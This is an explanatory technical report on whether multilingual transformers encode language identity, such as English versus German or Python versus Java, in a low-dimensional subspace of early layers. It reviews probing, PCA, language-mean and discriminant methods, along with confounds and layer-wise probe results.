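# Language identity as a low-dimensional subspace in the early layers of multilingual transformers

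## The claim and the concepts behind it

Developers train large language models on text in many languages, including natural languages such as English and German and programming languages such as Python and Java. Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a stack of layers and predict what comes next. The right continuation depends on the language, so a transformer must keep track of which language a text is in. This information, as distinct from what the text says, is called language identity. According to one hypothesis, language identity appears in a handful of directions within the first few layers, and other parts of the network use those directions to adapt to the language.

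Here is one function in Python and then in Java:

```
def area(w, h):
    return w * h
```

```
static int area(int w, int h) {
    return w * h;
}
```

And here is one sentence in English and in German:

> The cat is sleeping in the kitchen.
>
> Die Katze schläft in der Küche.

Suppose the program stops after `return w * h`. Those characters are the same in both versions, but Java needs a semicolon next and Python needs a line break. Similarly, "in" is a word in both English and German, but the next word is "the" in the English sentence and "der" in the German one. The last word isn't enough to predict what comes next, so the model has to use information from earlier in the text. The hypothesis is about where the network stores that information and in what form.

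### From text to activations

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, `return` may be one token and "Küche" two. It then swaps each token for its embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token wherever it occurs. The embedding of "in" is therefore the same in the English sentence and the German one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a model with embeddings and no layers, which could at best learn which token tends to follow which. After "in", it would give some probability to "the" and some to "der", in the same amounts for both sentences.

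Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts take in the token's current vector, compute a result and add it back to the vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by its weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result back. In this report, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

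Suppose the stream has three numbers per token and "in" has the embedding (1, 0, 2). In the German sentence, attention in the first layer carries information from "Die Katze" and adds (0, 3, 0), which makes (1, 3, 2). In the English sentence it adds (0, −3, 0), which makes (1, −3, 2). The middle number now differs between the languages, and the difference remains until some later layer subtracts it. Real streams have between several hundred and tens of thousands of numbers per token, so one layer has room to pass information to another without disturbing the rest.

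### Directions, subspaces and probes

In the toy case, one coordinate encodes language and nothing else. Real networks need not work this way, because rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed mixtures of coordinates.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the classic example from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris". The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" behaves like a direction for "capital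 of".

Such examples are limited evidence. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, an older collection of word vectors, solved 75% of one set of analogies like this but fewer than 30% of a larger set. Some features also need more than one direction. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle in at least two transformers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard the older assumption that every feature is one-dimensional as refuted. The hypothesis about language does not require that assumption, because a subspace can have more than one dimension.

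A subspace is everything one can reach by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, two give a plane, and the number of independent directions is the subspace's rank. *Talking Heads*, a study of how transformer layers pass information to one another, identifies a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 that earlier layers write to and later layers read, as part of a mechanism for suppressing particular items in a context. This is a precedent for the kind of channel that the language hypothesis proposes, though for a different property.

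Orthogonal projection splits an activation into the part inside a subspace and the part at right angles to it. For one direction *u* of length 1 and an activation *h*, the inside part is (*u*·*h*)*u*, where *u*·*h* means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. For example, if *u* is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *h* is (5, 5, 2), then *u*·*h* is 7, the inside part is (4.2, 5.6, 0), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6, 2). "Projecting out" the direction means keeping only the remainder. Projecting out several directions at right angles to one another means removing the inside part for each.

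A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from activations. For two languages, it consists of a direction and a threshold. If the direction is *u* and the threshold is 4, an activation *h* with *u*·*h* = 7 counts as German and one with *u*·*h* = 1 as English. For more languages, the probe computes one score per language and picks the highest. Projecting out *u* gives every activation a score of 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish the two languages. A new probe might still detect the language along other directions.

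A probe trained to identify language can use any difference between the labelled texts, so if the German texts are recipes and the English ones court rulings, it may detect topic instead. The usual remedy is parallel text, which has the same content in several languages. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) use, among other material, 250 grade-school mathematics problems, professionally translated so that each exists in eleven languages. Subtracting the activation for the English version of a problem from the activation for the German version cancels what the two have in common. The paper calls the remainder "language-associated variation" rather than pure language, because translation also changes the tokens, the wording and possibly the way the model represents the mathematics.

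### Four claims in one

The idea has a history. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) was already testing for a "language-identity" subspace in multilingual BERT, an early transformer for many languages. What tends to get lost is that the hypothesis makes several claims at once:

1. A linear probe can read the language from the activations.
2. Language identity occupies few dimensions.
3. It is present in the early layers.
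4. Other features depend on the language, and they do so through those few dimensions.

Some of these claims can hold while others fail. Language might be readable at every layer yet spread over hundreds of dimensions, or it might sit in a compact early subspace that nothing else in the network uses. Punglia and colleagues similarly distinguish what a subspace captures, whether it contains all the language information and how editing it changes behaviour, and they insist on separate evidence for each. Lee and colleagues add that a statement about linear representation is well defined only once it names the model, the layer, the feature and the data. This requirement applies to all four claims, and without those details "Transformers encode language in a subspace" is too vague to be proved false.

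Readability is the easiest claim to test. It requires a probe that performs well on texts outside its training set, and a check that the probe's accuracy comes from information in the activations, since a probe can also learn the task by itself. Ferrando and colleagues describe one such check, which is to randomise the labels and see how well the probe does. There is little dispute about the outcome for natural languages. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that word-level probes for ten languages reached at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model it tested, where guessing would give 10%.

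The claim that language identity is low-dimensional can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that a few directions are enough to tell the languages apart, which can be tested with a probe that is given only those directions. The stronger reading is that those directions contain all the information about language, which can be tested by projecting them out and training a new probe on what remains. The weaker reading is partly guaranteed by arithmetic, because the average activations for Python and Java differ along exactly one direction, and the differences among eleven such averages can span at most ten dimensions. Whether any information about language lies outside the subspace has to be determined by experiment.

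To test the claim about early layers, researchers train a probe at each layer of a model to identify the language, then compare accuracy across layers. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) did this for six models and five languages. Accuracy jumped by about 76 percentage points between the embeddings and the first layer, then stayed above 90%, so "early" should mean that language identity is present from the early layers, not that it is confined to them. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) found that activations cluster more by writing system in earlier layers, so a probe there could tell Russian from Thai by the alphabet without detecting language identity. Tokens that two languages share, such as "in", provide a stricter test.

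Dependence is the most interesting claim and the hardest to establish. Some features clearly ought to vary with the language. "Die" is an article in German and a verb in English. The expression `7 / 2` gives 3.5 in Python and 3 in Java, so a feature for "this value is a whole number" should respond differently to identical characters. But the feature might get its information directly from nearby keywords, without using the language subspace. Ruling that out requires an intervention that changes only the part of the activation inside the subspace, from its Java value to its Python value, and tests whether the feature shifts as it would in real Python code. This is a test of mediation, in which a cause acts through an intermediate variable. Probe results cannot replace this experiment. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use for this reason, and Ferrando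 and colleagues warn that an accurate probe establishes a correlation but does not show what the model does with the information.

### What a scatter plot can settle

The hypothesis is appealing partly because plots can show languages separating. *Getting More from Less* (2024) defines principal component analysis (PCA) as finding the few linear combinations of a set of variables that account for as much of their variance as possible. Researchers often plot their data on the first two of these components and colour the points by language. In one such plot, from *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025), English and Japanese token embeddings form two separate clouds.

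The plot suggests that language identity is readable, but does not establish even that. It shows only a sample of words specific to one language or the other, which leaves out the difficult cases, shared words, and it does not test a boundary on new data. A plot in which the languages overlapped would not count against readability either. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* found that, in the middle layers of most BLOOM models and all the Qwen3 models it examined, a probe did no better than guessing when given only the components that carry 98% of the variance. A probe given the components that carry the remaining 2% was right at least 99% of the time. Two other model families, OPT and XGLM, did not show this pattern.

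The plot provides even less evidence for the remaining claims. Its two dimensions are a plotting choice, and it leaves out any language information in other components. It shows only one layer, so testing a claim about depth would require plots of several layers. It can't test dependence either, because the activations are unaltered and so don't show how another feature would change if the language part changed.

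### Natural and programming languages

Natural and programming languages are worth studying together because the same network often handles both. A code model, for example, routinely processes English comments beside Java statements. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) decoded intermediate activations into words and found English words and programming keywords, which at first had higher probability than the output the task called for. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the two kinds of language share machinery. It is reason enough to test whether a low-dimensional subspace identifies programming languages such as Python, as others have tested for natural languages such as German.

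A programmer can translate a function from Python to Java exactly and check the translation by running both versions on the same inputs. This would reveal, for example, that `7 / 2` gives 3.5 in Python 3 but 3 in Java. Two good translators may disagree about the sentence about the cat, and no test can decide between them. Parallel programs also allow well-controlled studies of features other than language. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) used matching Java and Python examples to look for representations of data types such as integer or string. They trained probes on one language, tested them on the other, and report type representations that span the two. A feature present in both languages is a natural candidate for testing dependence.

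The drawback of using code is that its syntax makes the language easier to identify than it is for English and German text, which share most of an alphabet. `def` and a colon mean Python, while `static int`, braces and semicolons point to Java. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that probes could identify the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of three models, and it calls what the probes read "surface language identity". That cautious wording seems right. The activations were averaged over all the tokens of a program, including semicolons, so a probe that had learned only to detect semicolons might have scored very well.

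Methods do not always carry over either. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that techniques for interpreting neurons in natural-language models give poorer results when applied directly to source code, and attributes this to the formal structure, hierarchical organisation and executability of programs. A finding about German is a reason to look for the same thing in Java, but not yet evidence that it is there. A fair test would avoid tokens that give the language away and compare activations where the current token is the same in both languages, such as at the end of `return w * h`. Any difference there must come from elsewhere in the program.

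## How a language subspace is computed from activations

To project language out of an activation, or to test whether another feature depends on it, researchers first need an actual set of directions. They estimate these from samples of text, and the procedure is much the same from study to study:

1. Collect texts in each language.
2. Run the texts through the model and choose a layer.
3. Turn each text into one vector, either by keeping the activation at one token or by averaging over tokens.
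4. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average.
5. Find the directions along which the centred vectors vary most, and keep the first few.

Each step leaves room for choice, and different choices can give different subspaces for the same model.

### Texts, tokens and layers

The texts may or may not be translations of one another. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, drew 10,000 sentences per language from web pages without matching their content. Punglia and colleagues estimated their subspaces from 7,500 competition mathematics problems in English and machine translations of them into ten other languages. Web text is plentiful in many languages, but its topics vary between languages. Using parallel text controls for this variation, though such text is harder to get.

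A text of 50 tokens has 50 activations at each layer, so a method must combine them or choose one. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) averages over the tokens of each sentence, then over sentences, so that long sentences count no more than short ones. *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2025) keeps only the activation at the final token. This is reasonable because attention can bring information to that token from the whole text. If a chat template ends every prompt with the same tokens, the final token itself does not indicate the language.

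"The final token" can refer to more than one position. The template for GLM-Z1, one of the models Punglia and colleagues studied, ends each prompt with a marker that opens the model's reasoning. They compared the activation just before this marker with the one at its end. The cosine between the two averaged only 0.645, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The difference between the two vectors was on average 0.865 times as long as the earlier vector. Punglia and colleagues used the later position throughout and did not test whether their findings hold at the earlier one.

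Researchers usually estimate a separate subspace for each layer, because a direction that encodes language at layer 5 may not do so at layer 20. Centring the activations matters because those at a given layer tend to point in roughly the same direction whatever the text. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports an average cosine between random pairs of activations of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers where each model mixed its languages most. Without centring, the leading direction would mostly point from the origin towards the overall average, which doesn't help distinguish texts.

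### Covariance and principal components

Suppose there are *N* vectors with *d* numbers each, and call their average h̄. Their covariance matrix is

```
C = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ
```

The covariance matrix has *d* rows and *d* columns. The entry in row *j* and column *k* is the average product of the centred coordinates *j* and *k*, so it is positive if the two tend to rise together. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates.

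For a direction *v* of length 1, the variance of the data along *v* is vᵀCv. The direction with the greatest variance satisfies

```
C v = λ v
```

In words, multiplying *v* by the matrix stretches or shrinks it without turning it. A direction with this property is an eigenvector of *C*, and the number λ is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance along *v*. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The second component has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The share of variance that component *k* explains is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of them all:

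```
λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)
```

For example, if two coordinates each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, the first principal component is (0.71, 0.71), with variance 9, and the second is (0.71, −0.71), with variance 1. The first explains 90% of the total variance. Each component combines both coordinates, which is why PCA can pick up a property that the model spreads across many coordinates.

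Language labels play no part in this calculation. They do, however, help to explain its result, because they split the covariance matrix into two parts:

```
C = B + W
B = Σ p_ℓ (m_ℓ − h̄)(m_ℓ − h̄)ᵀ
```

Here p_ℓ is the fraction of texts in language ℓ and m_ℓ is the average activation for that language. *B* is the variance between the language means, and *W* is the variance among texts within a language, averaged over the languages. PCA ranks directions by the sum of the two, so a direction can rank first even if the language means are the same along it.

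### A worked example

In a simple example, half the texts are English and half are German. On axis 1, the English activations average −3 and the German ones +3, and the variance within each language is 1. Each mean is 3 away from the overall mean of 0, so the variance between languages is 9 and the total variance is 10. Axis 2 carries content, which has the same distribution in both languages. A third axis, when included, carries an unrelated property with very large variance.

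| Case | Axis 1 (language) | Axis 2 (content) | Axis 3 (unrelated) | First component | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak content | 10 | 4 | none | Language | 71.4% |
| Strong content | 10 | 25 | none | Content | 71.4% |
| Weak content with unrelated axis | 10 | 4 | 1,000 | Unrelated property | 98.6% |

Language is the first component when content is weak but the second when content is strong, even though the model encodes language the same way in both cases. The first component explains the same share of the variance each time (10 out of 14 and 25 out of 35), so the language component can't be identified from explained variances alone, only by checking the components against the labels.

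A probe can identify the language equally well in all three cases. If the values within each language follow a normal distribution, a probe that labels every activation above 0 on axis 1 as German is wrong about 0.13% of the time. Variance measures how much activations vary along a direction, but a probe only needs the gap between languages to be larger than the spread within each one.

A common shortcut is to keep just enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, but the unrelated axis can make this fail. That axis holds 1,000 of the 1,014 units of variance, so a 98% cutoff keeps it alone and discards both language, which holds about 1%, and content. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* used probes to show that real models can behave this way.

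Rescaling does not solve the problem. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) standardises its sentence vectors at each layer, then measures how far each sentence lies from each language's average. Standardising usually means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is sensible for comparing distances because it stops a few large coordinates from dominating. In the example, though, it would give every axis a variance of 1. All directions would then have equal variance, so PCA would not favour language over anything else.

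### Four ways to estimate the subspace

Punglia and colleagues write the activation for item *i* in language ℓ as a sum. An item is a piece of content, such as a mathematics problem, that may exist in several languages.

```
h(i, ℓ) = μ + c(i) + g(ℓ) + q(i, ℓ) + ε
```

Here μ is the overall average, c(i) is the effect of the content, and g(ℓ) is the effect of the language. The term q(i, ℓ) is an effect specific to one item in one language, such as an idiom that needs a clumsy paraphrase in German, and ε is the remainder. The sum was used to design a way of editing activations, but it also helps compare methods for estimating a subspace, which differ in the terms they remove before looking for directions.

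**Pooled PCA** removes only μ. It takes activations from all the languages together, computes *C* as above and keeps the top *r* eigenvectors. It needs neither labels nor translations. Treating the result as a language subspace assumes that g(ℓ) varies more than the other terms, and this assumption fails in the example with strong content. Punglia and colleagues scale the vectors to equal length, then use pooled PCA as a control to test whether a subspace built to capture language does better than the model's dominant directions.

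**PCA of parallel text** is the same calculation on a more carefully chosen sample. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, put translations of the same sentences through a model, merge and centre the activations at each layer, and take the first component as the language direction:

```
v = the unit vector that maximises Σ (vᵀ(h − h̄))²
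```

They used 50 parallel samples to map the languages and 200 to fit the steering direction. They justify using parallel samples by saying that language becomes the main source of variance once the content is constant. This is not quite right, because the content is constant only across the translations of a single sentence. The 50 sentences still differ from one another, so c(i) still varies in the pooled data. In the example with strong content, replacing the texts with perfect translations would leave the covariance matrix unchanged, and the first component would still be content.

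Parallel text guarantees that every language has the same mixture of content, so a difference between the language averages cannot come from some languages having more recipes than others. This helps only a method that compares the languages. The assumption about variance may still hold in a particular layer. It seems to have held in the final layer of the Qwen model that Goncharov and colleagues tested, where the first component alone separated pairs of languages well.

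**The language-mean method** uses the labels from the start. For each language, it averages the activations over *n* texts:

```
m_ℓ = (1/n) Σᵢ h(i, ℓ)
```

If the texts in each language have the same content, c(i) contributes the same amount to every language's average, while the contributions of q and ε shrink as *n* grows. The averages then differ almost entirely in g(ℓ). The subspace is spanned by the leading directions that remain after subtracting the mean of these averages from each one. The method requires language labels but not translations, and it assumes that a language shifts activations by a roughly constant amount whatever the text is about.

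In all three cases of the example, the German mean minus the English mean is 6 on axis 1 and 0 elsewhere, so this method recovers the language axis, given enough texts. With few texts, the unrelated axis interferes again. The difference between the means on that axis has a standard deviation of about 4.5 for 100 independent texts per language, which is nearly as large as the language difference, and about 0.45 for 10,000.

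**Within-item PCA** takes the opposite route and removes the content from each item separately. Punglia and colleagues subtract an item's average over its *L* translations, then scale each remainder to length 1:

```
R(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ) − (1/L) Σₜ h(i, t)
z(i, ℓ) = R(i, ℓ) / ‖R(i, ℓ)‖
```

One method scales the activations and subtracts each item's average across its translations, then centres the resulting z vectors and runs PCA on them. The scaling stops a few unusually large activations from dominating the result. The method needs parallel text, because without translations of the same item there is no item average to subtract. It assumes that translations differ along directions that recur across items, but these directions need not be the same for every item.

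Subtracting the item average removes c(i) completely, however strong the content is, but leaves g, q and ε. If every activation in the example had its own random value on the unrelated axis, rather than sharing one with its translation, subtraction would leave a variance of 500 there, and that axis would still be the first component. The language-mean method would average this noise away, but it would also average away a difference between German and English that appears in some items and reverses in others. Within-item PCA can detect such a difference. Which method is better depends on whether such differences count as language, which can't be determined from the sum above. Comparing their performance on real activations requires the experiments on removing the subspace.

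### Separating the common part from the language part

Studies that use the language-mean method often describe it as a decomposition. Put the *L* language means side by side as the columns of a matrix *M*. The aim is to approximate *M* with one vector common to all the languages, plus a few directions along which they differ:

```
minimise ‖M − a·1ᵀ − U·Γᵀ‖²
subject to a being at right angles to every column of U
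```

The vector *a* is the part common to all languages, and 1ᵀ is a row of ones that copies it into each column. The *r* columns of *U* span the language subspace, and each row of Γ gives one language's coordinates within it.

This formula comes from *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2020), which decomposed the weights of classifiers trained on different domains to get image and speech classifiers that would work on new kinds of data. Xie and colleagues applied the decomposition to sentence vectors from multilingual models, and Zhao and colleagues applied it to the activations of recent large language models.

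The solution takes four steps:

1. Average the columns of *M* to get a first estimate of the common part.
2. Subtract it from each column and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the principal directions of a set of vectors without first computing their covariance matrix. Keep the top *r* directions.
3. Add the common part back to get an approximation of *M*, and adjust the common part so that it is at right angles to those *r* directions.
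4. Subtract the adjusted common part from the approximation and apply SVD again to get *U*.

Requiring the common vector to be at right angles to the language-specific directions makes it unique. Piratla and colleagues point out that without this condition, one could add some of each specific direction to the common vector, adjust the coordinates to compensate, and fit the data equally well. For example, suppose two languages have means (4, 5) and (4, −1), which differ only on the second coordinate. The common vector could be their average, (4, 2), or it could be (4, 1) with different coordinates along the specific direction. Requiring a right angle fixes it at (4, 0).

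The language subspace is the second coordinate in every case. In general, changing the common part doesn't change the subspace, because it shifts all the columns by the same vector. The differences between the columns stay the same, and they already span the *r* directions from step 2. So, unless the average lies entirely inside the subspace, steps 3 and 4 return the same subspace as step 2. Anyone who doesn't need the common vector itself can stop after step 2.

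Earlier methods processed each language separately. Xie and colleagues describe one that subtracts a language's mean from its sentences and another that removes the leading principal components of those sentences. They object that it is impossible to tell from one language's data which properties belong to the language and which to the meaning. The second method has this problem in the example. After centring, the German texts have a variance of 1 on axis 1 and 4 on axis 2, so the first component it would remove is axis 2, which encodes content.

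### Why *L* languages give at most *L* − 1 dimensions

After centring, the language means add up to zero:

```
(m₁ − m̄) + (m₂ − m̄) + … + (m_L − m̄) = 0
```

Each of these vectors is therefore the negative of the sum of the others, so they span at most *L* − 1 dimensions. Two languages give a line, three give at most a plane, and eleven give at most the ten dimensions already mentioned.

A low rank is thus partly built into the language-mean method. Sorting English texts at random into eleven groups and averaging each group would also produce a ten-dimensional subspace. Finding ten dimensions for eleven languages is therefore not evidence that language is low-dimensional. Real languages would differ from random groups in how far apart their means are and in whether the directions still separate the groups on new texts.

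A dimension count well below *L* − 1 would be more informative. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* that a model could in principle use far fewer dimensions. They build a space in which each vector consists of a concept followed by an offset for the language, and the offsets are close together but distinct. The number of dimensions needed for the offsets grows with the logarithm of the number of languages, and 30 are enough for 7,000 languages. Trained models may still use many more, since the proof only shows what is possible.

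Researchers must also choose how many of the available directions to keep. Xie and colleagues keep all *L* − 1 by default. According to Piratla and colleagues, if their classifiers use no domain-specific directions, the common part can retain some domain-specific information. Using the maximum number leaves less of this information in the common part but makes it noisier, because it no longer benefits fully from averaging. They chose an intermediate number by testing on held-out data.

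Within-item PCA is not subject to the same limit. Each item contributes at most *L* − 1 dimensions, but different items may contribute different ones, so *n* items can span up to *n*(*L* − 1), or all *d* if that is smaller. This makes it better suited to finding out how many dimensions language takes up. The span itself is of little use for that, since a little noise can fill every dimension. Bafna and colleagues, who take the differences between all pairs of translations, use a softer count called the participation ratio:

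```
(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²
```

The sᵢ are singular values, which measure how far the data spread along each direction. Three equal values give a count of 3, and values of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4.

### Discriminant analysis and classifiers

The language-mean method uses *B*, the variance between languages, and ignores *W*, the variance within them. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses both. It looks for the direction that maximises the ratio

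```
vᵀBv / vᵀWv
```

and then for further directions in the same manner. In the example, this ratio is 9 on axis 1 and 0 on the other axes, so LDA picks out language however large the other variances are. Because *B* has rank at most *L* − 1, LDA is subject to the same limit as the language-mean method. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* applied it to 88 languages, with 4,000 activations from each, which allows for 87 axes.

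Dividing by *W* can favor an axis on which the languages differ only slightly. Suppose that, on a fourth axis, the language means were at ±0.03 and the variance within each language was 0.00005. The ratio there would be 18, twice that of axis 1, and the LDA direction would point almost entirely along the fourth axis even though the languages are a hundred times further apart on the first. That direction is correct for identifying the language but may be wrong for finding where language changes the activations most. LDA axes also need not be at right angles, so researchers must convert them to an orthogonal set before projecting them out.

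The directions can also come from the weights of a linear probe. A probe for *L* languages has one weight vector per language, but its prediction depends only on the differences between the languages' scores, so again at most *L* − 1 directions matter. Iterative Nullspace Projection trains a probe, projects out its directions, trains a new probe on what remains and repeats, so it can accumulate more than *L* − 1 directions. LEACE, a later method, computes in a single step an edit to the activations after which no linear probe can predict the language better than one that ignores the activations.

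Like any probe, these directions should be tested on texts held out from training. For parallel text, all translations of an item should go on the same side of the split, as Punglia and colleagues arranged for their probes. Otherwise, the test set may contain translations of texts used in training.

### What can pass for language

None of these methods uses a definition of language. Those that use labels capture any difference between the labeled groups of texts. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) mentions script, tokenization and subject area as differences that may be mistaken for language identity. The sample of texts therefore needs to be chosen carefully.

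**Sample balance** affects pooled PCA most directly. In the example with weak content, suppose 95% of the texts are English and 5% German. The variance between the language means drops from 9 to 0.95 × 0.05 × 6², which is 1.71. The total on axis 1 is then 2.71, less than the 4 on the content axis, so language is no longer the first component. Equal numbers of sentences may not be enough, because tokenizers split some languages into more tokens than others. For its token-level measurements, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* therefore drew 10,000 tokens from each language. The language-mean method weights each language equally regardless of how many texts it has, but the choice of languages still matters. If the set includes Spanish, French and Portuguese, whatever they have in common is counted three times.

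If the texts in two languages differ in topic, the estimated language direction can be tilted without any visible sign of error. In the earlier case of German recipes and English court rulings, suppose that German averages +2 on the content axis and English −2. The difference between the means is then (6, 4) instead of (6, 0), and the estimated language direction is (0.83, 0.55). Collecting more texts of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the tilt. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, which used web text, acknowledges that its language axes probably reflect differences in topic too. Code has the same problem if, for example, the Python files are for data analysis and the Java files are server software.

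Parallel text controls for topic but may introduce another difference. If all the translations start from English, as in the 7,500 mathematics problems, the contrast between English and the other languages is also a contrast between original and translated text. Similarly, a Python function translated from Java may keep Java habits that a Python programmer wouldn't choose.

**Text length** varies even when the meaning is the same. The Java version of `area` is longer than the Python one, and a sentence may take many more tokens in Telugu than in English. In a longer text, the opening tokens have less weight in an average over tokens, and the final token has more text before it. Either effect could separate the languages for reasons that have little to do with language identity.

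Token position is a closely related confound, and a serious one because it can account for much of the variance. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* plotted activations along the directions of greatest variance and found spirals that encoded token position. If the last token is typically the 30th in Python and the 45th in Java, a direction that encodes position will also separate the two languages. The paper avoided this problem by using sequences of exactly 512 tokens in every language. This is harder with parallel text, because cutting a program and its translation after the same number of tokens leaves them at different points in the computation. An alternative is to compare short and long programs in the same language. If a supposed Java direction also separates short Python programs from long ones, it at least partly encodes length or position.

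## At which layers language can be read, and where principal components find it

The methods above give each layer its own language subspace, so researchers can study how the representation of language identity changes with depth. The hypothesis places language identity "early" in the network, which could mean any of three things. Language is readable early if a probe can identify it from the activations of the first few layers. It is dominant early if it accounts for much of the variance there, so PCA would find it without labels. It is used early if it changes what the following layers compute.

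One of these properties can hold without the others. In the earlier toy example, the middle number of the vector for "in" differed between German and English after one layer, so a probe could read the language from it. But if the other two numbers varied by hundreds from text to text, PCA would rank the middle one last. And if every later layer before layer 20 gave it a weight of zero, the network would not use it until then.

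### Reading the language after one layer

*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* tested how well language can be read at every layer of six models, 268 layers by its own count. It used English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese sentences from XNLI, a collection of translated sentences for testing logical inference. At each layer, the study trained a probe on 5,000 sentences per language and tested it on another 2,500, using only the activation at the final token. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. In the table, figures are percentages of correct answers, and layer 0 is the embedding, before any layer has added to it.

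| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Last layer | Average over layers | Chinese, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 99.6 |
| OpenR1-7B | 18.5 | 92.8 | 97.2 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8 | 95.0 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 85.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.9 | 93.4 | 88.4 | 85.5 | 59.2 |

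Because accuracy jumps by about 76 points after layer 0, the paper suggests that separating languages is "an architecture-inherent mechanism". This inference depends on why accuracy was so low at layer 0. If every sentence ended in the same full stop, all the final tokens would have the same embedding and a probe could only guess the language, which would explain the 20% accuracy. A probe given the embedding of "Küche" instead would have a good chance of recognising German before any layer had run.

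The results for individual languages support this suspicion. At layer 0 of OpenMath2-8B, the probe got 20% of the English sentences right, 40% of the French and German ones, and none of the Spanish or Chinese ones. The paper reports 2,680 experiments, which works out at five runs for each layer and each of its two kinds of probe. The probe would get these scores if it labelled every sentence English in one run, French in two and German in two, which would happen if it received the same vector for every sentence.

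But punctuation alone doesn't quite explain the scores. Chinese normally uses a different full stop, "。", which has its own embedding, so the probe should have recognised many of the Chinese sentences, but it recognised only 2.4% of them in the three Qwen-based models. Padding, or a special token that the software adds to the end of every text, would explain this better. The paper does not identify the final tokens or report any test that controls for them.

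If the final token was the same in every language, the study in effect ran the stricter test proposed earlier, in which the current token does not reveal the language. The information about language at layer 1 must then have come from the rest of the sentence, and one round of attention was enough to bring it to the last token. This may have little to do with training. Even attention with random weights would mix some of the earlier embeddings into the last token's vector, and a mixture of "Die", "Katze" and "schläft" differs from a mixture of "The", "cat" and "sleeping". An untrained network might therefore show much of the same jump. Running the probes on one would help to test this, but the paper reports no such control.

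### How readable language remains

The paper also reports an average accuracy of 99.8% for its linear probes, but its own results give averages between 85.5% and 96.2% for the six models. Only the first and last layers of Llama-3.1-8B match the 99.8% figure. If the averages include layer 0, excluding it would raise each by two or three points, but GPT-OSS-20B would still be below 90%. The paper also wrongly claims that accuracy exceeds 90% at every layer after 0, since GPT-OSS-20B has an accuracy of 88.4% at its last layer.

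Chinese accounts for most of the shortfall. This is odd because it is the only one of the five languages with its own script, which should make it the easiest to recognise. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on Chinese falls from 96.9% at layer 1 to 59.2% at the last layer.

The activations may contain more information about Chinese than the linear probe extracted. The study also trained a small neural network as a more flexible probe, and it averaged 80.1% on Chinese across the layers of GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 71.6% for the linear probe. In the other five models, the two probes' overall averages differed by half a point or less. The study trained the probes for at most three passes over the data, so some of the failure could be due to the training.

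Even so, last-layer accuracy was above 96% in five of the six models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* provides stronger evidence, because its word-level probes reached at least 96% accuracy at every layer. They covered ten languages and 21 base models, from 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Natural languages can therefore be read in the early layers and usually stay readable in later ones.

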